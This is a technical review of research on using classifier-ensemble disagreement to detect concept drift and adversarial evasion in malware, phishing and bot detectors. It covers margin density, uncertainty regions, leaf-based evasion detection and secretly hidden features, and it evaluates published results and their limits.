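| D3M | None | Low once the network is trained | Few alarms in one hospital test | Same as the Detectron, plus large variation between training runs |

A complete shift can leave margin density unchanged, but some of the other methods would detect it. If a faulty update doubles every feature value, the Detectron should flag the change, because no training data lies near the new values to keep its classifiers in agreement.

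If malicious inputs move to exactly where the legitimate ones are, both MD3 and the Detectron miss the change. The Detectron's classifiers can't label the new inputs malicious without also misclassifying the legitimate training examples beside them. A simple test on each feature would catch the change, because the values typical of malicious inputs have disappeared. That is a reason for an operator worried about such shifts to run a feature test alongside a disagreement monitor, even though the feature test adds false alarms.

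No label-free method can detect a change that affects only the correct answers. If a company decides that newsletters now count as spam, the emails and the classifiers' votes stay the same while the error rate rises. Only new labels can reveal this, so an operator needs to label a small random sample from time to time, even if the monitor never raises an alarm.

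## Can disagreement flag individual evasive inputs?

Margin density can show that a stream of files has changed, but an operator also has to decide which files to open, block or inspect. To help with this, Smutz and Stavrou added a third outcome, "uncertain", to malware detectors' usual "benign" and "malicious" in 2016. At θ = 0.5, a file is uncertain if between 25% and 75% of the members vote "malicious". An operator can quarantine the uncertain files, run a slower automated analysis on them or ask an analyst to look.

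The third outcome catches the same evasive files as lowering the threshold for suspicion from 50% of the votes to 25%. Its advantage is that the operator can treat files with 25% to 75% of the votes differently from those that almost every member calls malicious. Files with 50% to 75% of the votes, which a majority vote would block, also get a second check.

Smutz and Stavrou tested this on PDFrate, a random forest with 1,000 trees, and on a second random forest they built from the data behind Drebin, the Android malware detector.

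### The cost on ordinary files

The PDF test used 110,000 documents that a network monitor had collected from web and email traffic. Smutz and Stavrou set 10,000 aside for retraining and classified the remaining 100,000. Antivirus scans months later identified 273 of these as malicious.

They used two versions of PDFrate. One was trained on Contagio, a public collection of 10,000 files, and the other on a university's collection of more than 100,000 files, whose exact contents are unpublished.

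| Files and training set | Benign | Uncertain, most votes "benign" | Uncertain, most votes "malicious" | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99,727 legitimate files, Contagio | 98,076 | 1,408 | 203 | 40 |
| 99,727 legitimate files, University | 99,217 | 360 | 95 | 55 |
| 273 malicious files, Contagio | 0 | 0 | 19 | 254 |
| 273 malicious files, University | 0 | 0 | 0 | 273 |

With the University training set, the ensemble was uncertain about 455 legitimate files, or 0.46%. A majority vote would have called 95 of them malicious, so adding the uncertain outcome reduced outright false alarms from 150 to 55. But the operator had to check the other 360 files, which a majority vote would have correctly accepted. The Contagio version was uncertain about 1.6% of legitimate files.

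Every malicious file received at least half the votes from both versions, so the region had no known evasions to catch. The field data therefore measures the drawbacks of the third outcome but provides little evidence of its benefit. A malicious file that had also evaded the antivirus programs would count as legitimate in this table.

### Files that imitate legitimate ones

Smutz and Stavrou measured the benefit using attacks that other researchers had developed against PDFrate. The first group of researchers started from 100 malicious files that the Contagio version recognised with high agreement, and altered them to make their features resemble those of legitimate files. The table shows how many of the altered files the Contagio version accepted.

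| What the attacker knew or targeted | Accepted by majority vote | Accepted with the "uncertain" outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Features only | 72 | 2 |
| Features and type of classifier | 85 | 7 |
| Features and training data | 74 | 10 |
| Features, training data and type of classifier | 95 | 33 |
| Features, targeting a support vector machine | 99 | 7 |
| Features and training data, targeting a support vector machine | 99 | 4 |

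The attacks nearly always got a majority of trees to vote "benign", but most of them stopped inside the region. One likely reason is that they could influence only 68 of PDFrate's 202 features, by Smutz and Stavrou's count in their 2015 report. Those 68 evidently mattered to most of the trees, but the other features kept many trees voting "malicious".

The operator could not have achieved the same result by keeping only the best trees. Smutz and Stavrou looked at the first 25 trees in the forest and found none that was consistently strong or weak across the attacks.

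Evasion worked much better when the attacker knew the training data. When Smutz and Stavrou gave the University version the files from the attacker who knew everything about the Contagio version, it accepted only 7 instead of 33. They recommend keeping the training data secret and hiding exact scores, since an attacker can use the scores to tell whether each change is helping.

These samples are small, so seven acceptances out of 100 are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 14%. The attackers were also trying to look legitimate, not to avoid the disagreement region. Attackers who tried to avoid it would be a harder test for the defender.

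### Malicious content inside legitimate files

The second group of attacks added malicious content to legitimate PDFs while changing as little else as possible. Smutz and Stavrou tested 100 files of each type.

| Added content | Accepted by Contagio version | Accepted by University version |
|---|---|---|
| Executable program | 77 | 0 |
| JavaScript | 30 | 0 |
| Another PDF | 93 | 81 |

The Contagio version accepted 67% overall, even with the third outcome. The University version accepted only the embedded PDFs, because PDFrate's feature extractor did not process the malicious part. Once the embedded file was extracted, 97.6% and 100% of the votes in the two versions were for "malicious". Smutz and Stavrou note that operational systems usually unpack such content first, which the public PDFrate website did not do.

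For the other two types, better training data helped more than the disagreement region did. A majority vote of the Contagio version would have accepted 99 of the files with programs and 97 of those with JavaScript. A majority vote of the University version would have accepted 4 and 22, and the disagreement region caught all 26 of these.

### Android malware from unfamiliar families

An attack can also evade a classifier simply by being new. The Drebin data groups malware into families of related programs, so Smutz and Stavrou removed one family at a time from the training data and tested the classifier on that family.

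The original Drebin detector is a linear support vector machine with over 500,000 binary features, many of them specific names or addresses. Smutz and Stavrou reduced these to 891 more durable features and trained a forest of 1,000 trees. By majority vote, the forest detected 92.3% of familiar malware and wrongly flagged 1.06% of legitimate apps, close to the original's 94% and 1%.

For unfamiliar families, the forest labelled an average of 75.2% of samples uncertain and 8.2% malicious, or 83.4% combined. The original detector labelled 50.6% malicious. Leaving out three unusual families raises the forest's combined figure to 89.7%, but the forest largely failed to flag two of those three, so 83.4% is the fairer summary. Of those two, family R is hard to detect with Drebin's features under any training, and family Q is detectable only if the training data includes it.

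The comparison also favours the forest because the forest flagged more legitimate apps. At θ = 0.5, about 4.5% of them were uncertain and another 0.35% were labelled malicious, so an operator would have to deal with almost five times as many flagged legitimate apps as with the original detector. The original would also have caught more new malware if its threshold had allowed that many false alarms. The test shows that most unfamiliar malware splits the forest's vote, but it doesn't establish how much of the improvement comes from measuring disagreement rather than from flagging more apps.

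### How many legitimate files does each catch cost?

The number of false flags depends on θ. Smutz and Stavrou varied θ for the University version of PDFrate, using the altered files from the attacker who knew everything about the Contagio version. The last two columns below are calculated from their rates, assuming that one file in 10,000 is such an attack.

| θ | Attacks accepted | Legitimate files found uncertain, per 10,000 | Uncertain legitimate files per attack exposed |
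|---|---|---|---|
| No region | 84% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 69% | 6 | 19 |
| 0.3 | 12% | 26 | 29 |
| 0.4 | 7% | 34 | 37 |
| 0.5 | 7% | 46 | 49 |
| 0.7 | 6% | 83 | 88 |
| 0.8 | 0% | 127 | 127 |
| 0.9 | 0% | 301 | 301 |

At θ = 0.5, the calculation is

10,000 × 0.00456 ≈ 46 uncertain legitimate files for each attack present

46 / 0.93 ≈ 49 for each attack exposed

An uncertain file therefore has only about a 2% chance of being one of these attacks. That is still 200 times the chance for a file picked at random, so the flag is useful for deciding which files to inspect, but it is much too weak to justify deleting a file automatically. Checking 46 files at ten minutes each would take an analyst nearly eight hours. A slower automated check might take almost none of the analyst's time.

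Most of the benefit comes from raising θ from 0.1 to 0.3, which flags another 57 attacks out of 100 as uncertain, along with about 20 more legitimate files per 10,000. Raising it from 0.7 to 0.8 flags the last six attacks, but at this base rate it also flags about 740 more legitimate files for each extra attack.

Here θ = 0.4 was better than 0.5, since it exposed the same number of attacks with a quarter fewer false flags, but an operator couldn't have known this without the attack files. The number of false flags per attack exposed also rises in proportion as attacks become rarer. If attacks were one in 100,000, θ = 0.5 would give about 490 uncertain legitimate files for each attack exposed.

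### Retraining on the flagged files

Checking uncertain files also produces labels, which the operator can use to reduce later false flags. Smutz and Stavrou tested this with the 10,000 files they had set aside. The Contagio version gave 200 of them more than 25% of the votes for "malicious", so an operator would have had to investigate them anyway. Smutz and Stavrou added these 200 files to the training set with correct labels and compared the result with adding random selections or all 10,000.

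| Files added to training | Legitimate files found uncertain | Legitimate files labelled malicious |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,611 | 40 |
| 2,500 at random | 363 | 32 |
| 5,000 at random | 271 | 12 |
| 7,500 at random | 218 | 7 |
| 200 flagged | 209 | 12 |
| All 10,000 | 182 | 5 |

Retraining with the 200 flagged files achieved 98% of the reduction in uncertain files with 2% of the labelling. It worked slightly better than retraining with 7,500 random files. Smutz and Stavrou did not test 200 random files, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain would have come from adding just any local data. The paper's conclusion gives an uncertain rate of 0.2%, which matches the version retrained on all 10,000 files, but the University version's rate was 0.46%.

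Before retraining, all 273 malicious files had at least half the votes. Afterwards, 14 had less than half, whichever additions were used. Smutz and Stavrou regard this change as harmless because the 14 files stayed in the region. But a majority vote would now have missed them, and further retraining on mostly legitimate files could push such files out of the region. Smutz and Stavrou did not repeat the imitation attacks on the retrained forests, so it is unclear whether retraining made evasion easier.

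One figure in this experiment looks wrong. Smutz and Stavrou report that a majority vote would have missed 14 malicious files among the 200, but the part of the data they came from contained only 24 malicious files. The same classifier missed none of the 273 malicious files in the other part. The data was split at random, so such a difference is extremely unlikely.

### Reading the leaves instead of the votes

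Smutz and Stavrou thought attacking a random forest directly was impractical because its boundary is so complex. This was already doubtful in 2015, when *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* found that tree ensembles were the easiest models to evade in its tests. Its attack finds the smallest change that moves an input across an ensemble's boundary. Other attacks search for changes that make the ensemble confidently wrong, and a detector that relies on split votes will tend to miss those.

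*Detecting Evasion Attacks in Deployed Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Perini and colleagues, 2023) proposes using information that voting discards. Each tree sends an input to one leaf, so a forest of 1,000 trees produces a list of 1,000 leaves. Voting keeps only the class of each leaf, so two inputs can get the same unanimous vote even if they reach completely different leaves.

Most of the possible lists never occur in the training data. On a housing dataset with eight features and 20,600 examples, Devos and colleagues counted 385,214 possible lists for an ensemble of eight small trees. They expected evasive inputs to produce unusual lists, because an attacker changes a few features just enough to replace some leaves with leaves of the other class.

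Their method, OC-score, compares a new input's leaves with those of correctly classified training examples from the predicted class. If lₘ is the leaf that the input reaches in tree m, and lₘ′ is the leaf that a training example reaches, then

OC-score = min Σ 1[lₘ ≠ lₘ′]

where the sum counts the trees in which the leaves differ, and the minimum is over the training examples. Suppose an input reaches leaves 2, 1, 3, 1 and 4 in five trees, and all five leaves vote "legitimate". Agreement is 1. If the most similar legitimate training example reached leaves 2, 5, 6, 3 and 7, the two differ in four trees and the score is 4, which may be high enough to flag the input.

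Devos and colleagues compared OC-score with a measure they call ambiguity, which is 1 minus agreement, calculated from the ensemble's probability for one class instead of from votes. They used eight datasets and four attacks. Two of the attacks tend to stop just past the decision boundary, and the other two produce confident errors.

Each figure below is an area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen normal input. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

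| Ensemble | Low-confidence attacks: ambiguity / OC-score | High-confidence attacks: ambiguity / OC-score |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.99 / 0.98 | 0.76 / 0.95 |
| Boosted trees | 0.98 / 0.94 | 0.63 / 0.97 |
| Forest trained to resist attacks | 0.98 / 0.93 | 0.70 / 0.93 |

Disagreement is nearly perfect at detecting attacks that stop near the boundary, where it slightly outperforms the leaf method. It is much worse at detecting confident errors, especially with boosted trees, each of which is trained to correct the errors of the trees before it. An operator could reasonably use both measures, since disagreement takes less than a hundredth of a millisecond to compute.

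The results don't show how many false flags OC-score would cause in practice. Half the test inputs were attacks. When attacks are rare, OC-score could rank inputs well on average and still put many normal ones above the threshold. The attacks also targeted the tree ensembles and weren't designed to reach familiar leaves. A legitimate file made by new software might reach unfamiliar leaves too, so OC-score could flag it as evasive.

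OC-score searches its stored examples for every input. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani consider this too slow for the networks inside vehicles, which can carry almost 9,000 messages per second. In *Real-Time Evasion Detection in Tree Ensemble Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems*, they replaced the search with an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce typical lists of leaves and reproduces unusual ones poorly. Their system, Maverick, was 85 to 563 times faster than OC-score with the same detection accuracy.

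Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani also offer a proof that the two methods are equivalent, but it assumes that an evasive input always has a higher OC-score than a normal one. Devos and colleagues proved only that this holds on average, under assumptions about which leaves attacks reach. The measured accuracy is therefore better evidence for Maverick than the proof. *Adversarial Evasion Attacks Detection for Tree Based Ensembles* likewise learns a representation from the trees' structure. It reports better detection than earlier methods and does not require changing the ensemble.

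### Does uncertainty still find errors as malware changes?

A longer test on Android apps had less favourable results than the 2016 study. In *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) trained ten classifiers on apps from 2021 and ran them on apps from 2022 to 2024. Each month, the classifiers learned from 400 newly labelled apps chosen by uncertainty. They evaluated 16 ways of scoring confidence over the last 30 months of the test.

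None of the scores placed more than a third of a month's errors among the 400 apps it rated most uncertain. A random forest's class probability, which is close to a vote share, captured 29.6%, while choosing 400 apps at random would have captured 11.7%. The forest's uncertainty also became worse at separating wrong predictions from right ones. The chance that the forest was less certain about a wrong prediction than about a right one fell from 72% in the first six months to 64% in the last six.

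Herzog and colleagues then withheld verdicts on the most uncertain apps, with a threshold set to withhold about 400 per month. For the forest, this lowered the F1 score on the remaining apps from 37.8% to 24.7%. F1 combines the share of malware detected with the share of detections that are correct:

F1 = 2 × detections / (2 × detections + misses + false alarms)

Withholding uncertain verdicts can reduce errors and still lower F1. Suppose a classifier detects 40 malicious apps, misses 60 and raises 20 false alarms, which gives an F1 of 0.50. If it withholds 30 of the detections, 10 of the misses and 15 of the false alarms, errors fall from 80 to 55, but F1 falls to 0.27 because the classifier was uncertain about most of its correct detections.

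The Drebin forest showed the same pattern in 2016. It classified only 8.2% of unfamiliar malware as malicious and left most of the rest uncertain. This is acceptable if someone checks the uncertain apps, and Herzog and colleagues point out that their score doesn't include the results of such a check. If nobody checks these apps and the system lets them through, allowing an "uncertain" outcome can make detection worse.

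Work on Windows malware has found a similar trade-off. In *Enhancing Decision-Making in Windows PE Malware Classification During Dataset Shifts*, Yumlembam, Issac and Jacob (2025) combined boosted trees with ten neural networks with different random starting points. On packed programs, whose contents are compressed or disguised, accuracy fell to about 72%. An earlier method of rejecting doubtful predictions still accepted 22.8% of the incorrect predictions. Using the networks' uncertainty instead reduced this to 16%.

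In that test, Yumlembam and colleagues calculated the entropy of the networks' average prediction, the average entropy of their separate predictions, and the difference between the two. Only the difference isolates disagreement, since it is zero when all ten networks give the same probability, even if that probability is close to 0.5. The other two measures did best on the packed programs, which suggests that the uncertainty in each network's prediction added useful information beyond the disagreement between networks.

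Even on familiar data, rejecting predictions with a threshold on the combined probability stopped 1,400 of 1,496 wrong predictions but also withheld 27,478 correct ones, or about 20 for each error stopped.

Several systems from 2026 use disagreement alongside other signals. *EGAMA-RC* (2026), which analyses traces of malware in computer memory, combines disagreement with confidence, entropy, margin and the variance between models. With two classes, confidence, entropy and margin all depend on a single probability and rank inputs identically, so the five signals provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. *Quantifiable Uncertainty* (2026) measures how confident and stable language-model agents are when they reason about a file, which avoids the computation needed to run large ensembles on raw program files.

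Giving classifiers different features makes them disagree more, though the increase can be modest. *Image-Based Techniques and Ensemble Soft Voting for Malware Classification* (2026) compared 15 classifiers that assigned malware to families, each using one of three kinds of features. Pairs using different kinds disagreed on 22% of test files, compared with 17% for pairs using the same kind.

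## Can disagreement score attacks, and does hiding features help?

Smutz and Stavrou used disagreement to judge individual files. Sethi and colleagues used it to score whole attacks, with a measure called adversarial margin density. It covers only the attack inputs that the deployed classifier accepts as legitimate, and gives the fraction of them that fall in the disagreement region of an ensemble trained on the original data:

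adversarial margin density = accepted attacks in the region / all accepted attacks

The scoring ensemble is separate from the deployed classifier. In the experiments it had 50 linear support vector machines, each trained on a random half of the features, and θ was 0.5.

Sethi and colleagues take a high score to mean that the attacker imitated only some of the informative features, so the operator can detect the attack and retrain the classifier. In their example with two binary features, legitimate training inputs are (1, 1), malicious ones are (0, 0), and the classifier accepts any input with at least one 1. If an attacker sends (1, 0), the operator can block it by retraining on the second feature alone. If the attacker sends (1, 1), the attack is identical to a legitimate input, and no classifier that uses these two features can separate them. Two classifiers with one feature each would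 disagree about (1, 0) but agree about (1, 1).

Calculating the score requires knowing which inputs are attacks, so it can be used to compare designs in the laboratory. A live detector such as MD3 measures only the mixture of attacks and ordinary inputs. Suppose 10% of ordinary inputs fall in the region and one input in five is an accepted attack. If the attacks score 0.65, margin density rises from 0.10 to 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.21. If they score 0.08, it falls to 0.096, a change too small for an operator to notice.

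### Ten binary features

The feature-count model gives a baseline for an attacker who chooses inputs at random. Ten binary features give 1,024 possible inputs, and 386 of them have more than half their features set to the legitimate value. Suppose the deployed classifier accepts exactly those 386.

| Features set to the legitimate value | Number of inputs | In the region, one feature per member | In the region, five features per member |
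|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 210 | Yes | Yes |
| 7 | 120 | Yes | No |
| 8 | 45 | No | No |
| 9 | 10 | No | No |
| 10 | 1 | No | No |

The expected score is 330/386 ≈ 0.85 for one-feature members and 210/386 ≈ 0.54 for members that take the majority of five features. Only one of the 386 accepted inputs is a perfect copy of the legitimate one.

On artificial data with ten equally informative features, Sethi and colleagues measured a score of only 0.28. Their support vector machines had five features each, so the fair comparison for their score is 0.54. Their use of continuous features doesn't explain the gap. If random inputs have ten continuous features and each member sums five of them with equal weights, a normal approximation still puts about half of the accepted inputs in the region.

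A more likely reason is that the simulated attacker doesn't choose at random. Sethi and Kantardzic describe it as blending inputs that the classifier has already accepted. Averaging these inputs tends to even out each one's least convincing features, so more members accept the blend. This can't be the whole explanation, though. On a version of the data with two features, random choice would give a score of about 0.5, but the simulation scored 0.85. The score evidently depends on how the researchers simulate the attack as well as on the classifier.

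### Tight boundaries, ensembles and random answers

A one-class model learns from legitimate inputs alone and rejects anything that doesn't closely resemble them. Sethi and colleagues compared this design with a two-class linear classifier on the two artificial datasets and on recordings of mouse movements, used to tell people from bots. The last column below is the share of attacks accepted times the fraction of those that lie outside the region.

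| Data | Design | Attacks accepted | Adversarial margin density | Attacks accepted and outside the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, 2 features | One-class | 56% | 0 | 56% |
| Artificial, 2 features | Two-class | 89% | 0.85 | 13% |
| Artificial, 10 features | One-class | 4% | 0 | 4% |
| Artificial, 10 features | Two-class | 99% | 0.28 | 71% |
| Mouse movements | One-class | 88% | 0 | 88% |
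| Mouse movements | Two-class | 99% | 0.14 | 85% |

Because of the zero scores, Sethi and colleagues argue that a tight boundary can be a bad long-term strategy. It is harder to cross, but an attack that crosses it looks just like legitimate traffic.

The last column supports this less clearly. The one-class model was much worse on the two-feature data, much better on the ten-feature data and about the same on the mouse movements. A score of zero can mislead. In the binary example, a model that requires all ten features accepts only the perfect copy and rejects the other 385 inputs that a majority vote would accept. The score drops to zero because the model already rejects every attack that disagreement could have exposed, but a random guess still hits the perfect copy once in 1,024 tries, as often as before.

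Their concern is stronger for an attacker who learns from rejections, since a tight model's responses guide the attacker towards the legitimate data. They measured the share of attacks that fell inside a one-class boundary around the legitimate training inputs, and it averaged 49 percentage points higher for the one-class design. That figure is hard to interpret because the boundary had the same type and settings as the one-class defender, yet on the ten-feature data the defender accepted 4% of attacks while the boundary supposedly contained 67%.

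Ensembles did no better than single classifiers at stopping these attackers. Over five datasets, the shares of attacks accepted by a random subspace ensemble and by a single support vector machine that relied on few features differed by an average of one percentage point. This seems to contradict the usual advice. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (2020) describes earlier work in which averaging linear classifiers, or spreading weight more evenly over the features, made evasion harder.

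Both findings can be right, because the attackers want different things. A spammer with a particular message to deliver must change more of it when the filter spreads its weight across features. The attacker in the simulation has no particular message and counts any accepted input as a success. That attacker's chances depend on how much of the feature space the classifier labels legitimate, which is about the same for both designs. But the simulation doesn't check whether an accepted set of feature values belongs to a working phishing page or a useful bot, so it probably overstates how easily real attackers get past a classifier.

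A defender can also make the ensemble's answers unpredictable. Sethi and colleagues tested an ensemble that answers at random in proportion to its votes, so it accepts an input 80% of the time if 80% of the votes are for "legitimate". Attack success fell by an average of 22.9%, but rose again by 16.7% once the simulated attacker allowed for the randomness. That left it about 5% lower than against the ordinary ensemble. Legitimate users would also get inconsistent verdicts on borderline inputs.

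An earlier experiment, described as a preliminary exploration, was more encouraging. In *Leveraging Sociological Models for Predictive Analytics* (2012), a system switched at random between two spam filters, each using ten features drawn at random from a set of 20. Its accuracy on attack spam was 86.8%, compared with 66.1% for one filter using all 20 features. Sethi and colleagues also cite theoretical work in which the best strategy is to choose classifiers with equal probability against a targeted attacker and not to randomise against an indiscriminate one. Researchers still propose randomised designs. *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (2026) trains each classifier on a distinct set of features and, for every prediction, adds up the probabilities from a random selection of classifiers.

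### When the attacker avoids the region

An attacker can aim for inputs on which classifiers agree. Sethi and colleagues simulated such attackers on five datasets, against a random subspace ensemble of 50 linear support vector machines. Two of the datasets contain handwritten digits, with one digit treated as legitimate and another as malicious. Disagreement scores fell from a range of 0.19–0.73 to 0.002–0.22, and the ensemble still accepted 99.9% of the attackers' inputs.

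At a score of 0.002, only two in a thousand accepted attacks fall in the region. Many ordinary streams normally have a higher margin density, so any change the attack caused would be a decrease.

Sethi and colleagues responded by leaving half the features out of the deployed classifier. Users still submit complete inputs, but the classifier ignores the hidden features, so attackers can't learn from its answers how important those features are. The scoring ensemble uses all the features. The last column of the table gives the share of attacks that a classifier trained only on the hidden features would also have accepted.

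| Data | Score, ordinary attacks | Score, attackers avoid the region | Score, attackers avoid the region and half the features are hidden | Attacks accepted on the hidden features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, 10 features | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 67% |
| Mouse movements | 0.19 | 0.002 | 0.08 | 65% |
| Phishing pages | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 47% |
| Digits 0 and 8 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.65 | 32% |
| Digits 7 and 1 | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0.52 | 32% |

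Hiding features restored much of the disagreement that attackers had removed, but the deployed classifier still accepted 99% of the attacks. In the binary model, if an attacker sets the five visible features correctly and the five hidden ones at random, 6 of the 32 possible hidden settings leave the input in the region for five-feature members. This predicts a score of 0.19, close to the 0.17 measured on the artificial data.

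Averaged over the five datasets, the hidden features would have let through 49% of the attacks, about the same as a coin toss, as one would expect if the attacker knows nothing about the hidden half. Secrecy keeps the attacker from learning which values look legitimate, but some inputs can still have those values by chance.

The last column also suggests that the operator could make better use of the hidden features by comparing the deployed classifier directly with one that uses only those features. The scoring ensemble mixes hidden and visible features, so many of its members have enough correctly imitated features to be fooled. In the direct comparison, the two classifiers would disagree on about 35% of the attacks on mouse movements, whereas 8% fall in the ensemble's region. On the phishing pages, the direct comparison would do slightly worse, at about 53% compared with 56%.

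### What does it cost to use fewer features?

Accuracy without attacks stayed at 100% on the artificial data and the mouse movements. It fell from 93.1% to 89.4% on the phishing pages, from 97.1% to 95.1% on one pair of digits, and from 99.5% to 94.9% on the other.

Chen, Tondi and colleagues (2018), in *Secure Detection of Image Manipulation by means of Random Feature Selection*, provide a formula that helps to explain why the cost varies. They model the two classes as normal distributions with the same spread and opposite means, u and −u. The error rate of the best detector then depends only on

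z = √(uᵀ Σ⁻¹ u)

where Σ describes how much the features vary and how strongly they are correlated. A larger z means fewer errors. For k independent features that each have a mean of ±μ and a standard deviation of σ, this simplifies to z = √k · μ/σ, so removing half the features divides z by √2.

If z is 4 with all the features, removing half of them raises the error rate from 0.003% to 0.23%, which hardly matters. If z starts at 2, removing half raises the rate from 2.3% to 7.9%. On the artificial data of Sethi and colleagues, a single feature has a z of 5, so the classifier can spare almost any of them.

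Chen and colleagues used this method to detect whether someone had altered an image, for example with a median filter, which smooths it. Their detector used a secret random subset of a large set of features. The attacker knew the full set, the training data and the type of detector, but not the subset, and so attacked a detector that used every feature. Attacks had to be considerably stronger to succeed, and accuracy without attacks barely fell. This is independent support for secret feature selection, but the attacker could not send test inputs to the detector, unlike the attackers that Sethi and colleagues simulated.

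*Effectiveness of random deep feature selection for securing image manipulation detectors* (2019) extends the method to neural networks. It uses a trained network only to compute features, selects some of them with a secret key and trains a second detector on the selection.

### Predict-Detect

In their other 2018 paper, Sethi and Kantardzic used hidden features to build a drift detector called Predict-Detect. It ranks the features by how well each one separates the classes, using a statistic that compares the gap between the class averages with the spread within each class. It then assigns the ranked features alternately to two sets, so that both contain some of the best ones. A random split could put most of the informative features in the same set.

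Predict-Detect gives one set of features to a public classifier, which answers users, and the other to a hidden classifier, whose answers never leave the system. It keeps a moving average of how often the two disagree. It otherwise works much like MD3, and the operator retrains both classifiers after a confirmed drift.

After an attack, the operator can either keep the same feature split, which keeps the hidden features secret, or rank and split the features again. A new split lets the classifiers adapt if the attack has changed which features are informative, but it moves some hidden features into the public classifier.

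Sethi and Kantardzic tested both versions on simulated streams in which half the inputs were malicious. In the main test, each stream had 100,000 inputs and five successive attacks, each aimed at the classifier as it stood after its latest retraining. The table shows accuracy, with the number of drifts detected in brackets.

| Data | No retraining | MD3 | Predict-Detect, same split | Predict-Detect, new split | Every input labelled |
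|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 55.1% | 54.9% (0) | 87.7% (5) | 90.5% (5) | 94.8% (5) |
| Mouse movements | 54.8% | 54.9% (0) | 96.5% (6) | 96.8% (5) | 97.6% (4) |
| Phishing pages | 50.7% | 62.4% (2) | 93.1% (6) | 94.7% (5) | 95.7% (5) |
| Digits 0 and 8 | 52.9% | 73.0% (2) | 91.5% (7) | 93.5% (5) | 95.0% (5) |

With a new feature split after each attack, Predict-Detect signalled 20 drifts for 20 attacks, while MD3 signalled four. Each warning requires 1,000 labels, or 1% of the stream, so detecting five attacks separately takes at least 5%. The two versions of Predict-Detect used 5.5% on average. The version that kept its original split raised at least four unnecessary warnings and was less accurate on every dataset.

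MD3 did badly because the simulated attackers avoided the region it monitors. On the artificial data and the mouse movements, using it was no better than never retraining. This shows that an operator can lose nearly all the benefit of MD3 without any sign that something is wrong.

Sethi and Kantardzic recommend hiding between 25% and 50% of the features. With either 25% or 50% hidden, Predict-Detect raised one warning for a single attack on each of the four datasets. With 10% hidden, it raised two warnings on the phishing pages and three on the digits.

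### Finding the attacks when they are rare

In practice, attacks usually make up much less than half of the traffic. If 5% of inputs are attacks and an operator labels 25 at random after a warning, only one or two will be attacks, which is very little to retrain on. Sethi and Kantardzic therefore choose up to half of the inputs to label from those on which the public and hidden classifiers disagree, and the rest at random from the others.

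They tested this on the artificial data. The table shows the share of labelled inputs that were attacks and the F1 score over the whole stream.

| Attacks in the stream | Inputs labelled after a warning | Random choice: attacks found / F1 | Disagreement first: attacks found / F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 of 500 | 52% / 0.92 | 56% / 0.89 |
| 10% | 50 of 500 | 10% / 0.72 | 43% / 0.86 |
| 5% | 25 of 500 | 4% / 0.66 | 48% / 0.84 |

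In the last row, about 12 of the 25 labelled inputs were attacks, compared with one when inputs were chosen at random. Since at most half of the 25 were chosen for disagreement, nearly all the inputs chosen that way must have been attacks. When half the stream was malicious, choosing by disagreement did no better than choosing at random.

The artificial classes are so far apart that the two classifiers hardly ever disagree about an ordinary input. Real classes are less clearly separated. When Sethi and Kantardzic split the phishing features in two, the weaker half gave an accuracy of 92.1%. Two classifiers with that accuracy and independent errors would disagree on about 15% of ordinary inputs. Given 950 legitimate pages and 50 attacks, they would disagree on about 138 of the legitimate pages and, going by the earlier results for hidden features, about 26 of the attacks. Roughly one disagreement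 in six would then be an attack, which is three times better than choosing at random but far from the near-perfect selection on the artificial data. Sethi and Kantardzic still reported better F1 scores than random choice on all four datasets when 10% of inputs were attacks.

### How well does the secret hold?

Hiding features seems to conflict with Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography that a system should stay secure even if its opponent knows how it works. Sethi and colleagues reply that the attacker can know every feature, and that the operator conceals only how important some of them are. This reply overstates how well the method satisfies the principle, because the method's protection depends on the attacker not knowing which features are important.

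A better defence is that cryptography does allow secrets, provided they are hard to guess and easy to replace. A random subset like the one Chen and colleagues use is a reasonable key by this standard. Dealing features alternately from a ranking doesn't meet it, because someone with similar training data could produce a similar ranking and would then have only two sets to choose between. Predict-Detect could fix this by tossing a coin for each successive pair of features in the ranking to decide which one goes to the public classifier. The 46 features of the phishing data would then allow 2²³, or about 8.4 million, possible splits, and both sets would still contain good features.

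The split between public and hidden features is harder to replace safely because each new split uses some previously hidden features in public. Sethi and Kantardzic acknowledge that an attacker could combine information gathered over several rounds. They suggest keeping a split for as long as it still gives accurate classifiers.

An operator who blocks every input on which the two classifiers disagree can also reveal the hidden features, because an attacker can learn about them from which inputs get through. Predict-Detect avoids this by using disagreement only to monitor the stream, but the first attacks then succeed, and more follow until the operator has labelled a batch and retrained.

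Hiding one kind of information may also do little to stop an attacker who has enough of another kind. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) demonstrates this for poisoning attacks, which corrupt the training data. Its attacks got past defences that relied on secrecy, even though the secret information stayed hidden.

### Features that move together

A hidden feature protects the operator only if an attacker can change the visible features without also changing the hidden one. If the public classifier counts the JavaScript objects in a PDF and the hidden classifier measures the total length of the JavaScript, removing the code evades both classifiers.

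Alternate dealing makes this more likely. Two features that measure nearly the same thing usually separate the classes about equally well, so they end up next to each other in the ranking and go to different classifiers. Sethi and Kantardzic recognise that correlated features need a more sophisticated split, and suggest methods that give each classifier features that are uncorrelated with one another. That can help accuracy, but it would also separate near-duplicates. To keep the hidden features secret, the operator needs to do the opposite and give all the JavaScript features to the same classifier.

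The Predict-Detect paper checked whether real datasets can be split by dividing the features of five security datasets into two sets and measuring the accuracy of a classifier trained on the weaker set. It was within 1.1 points of the full classifier on four datasets and 4.2 points lower on the phishing pages. Two collections of emails could be divided into ten sets with a loss of less than 10%. This shows that the data contains a lot of duplicated information, which Predict-Detect needs. But features can duplicate each other because they independently reflect the same class or because they measure the same part of the input. Only the first kind of duplication is useful for catching attacks, and accuracy is the same for both, so the check doesn't show which kind a dataset has.

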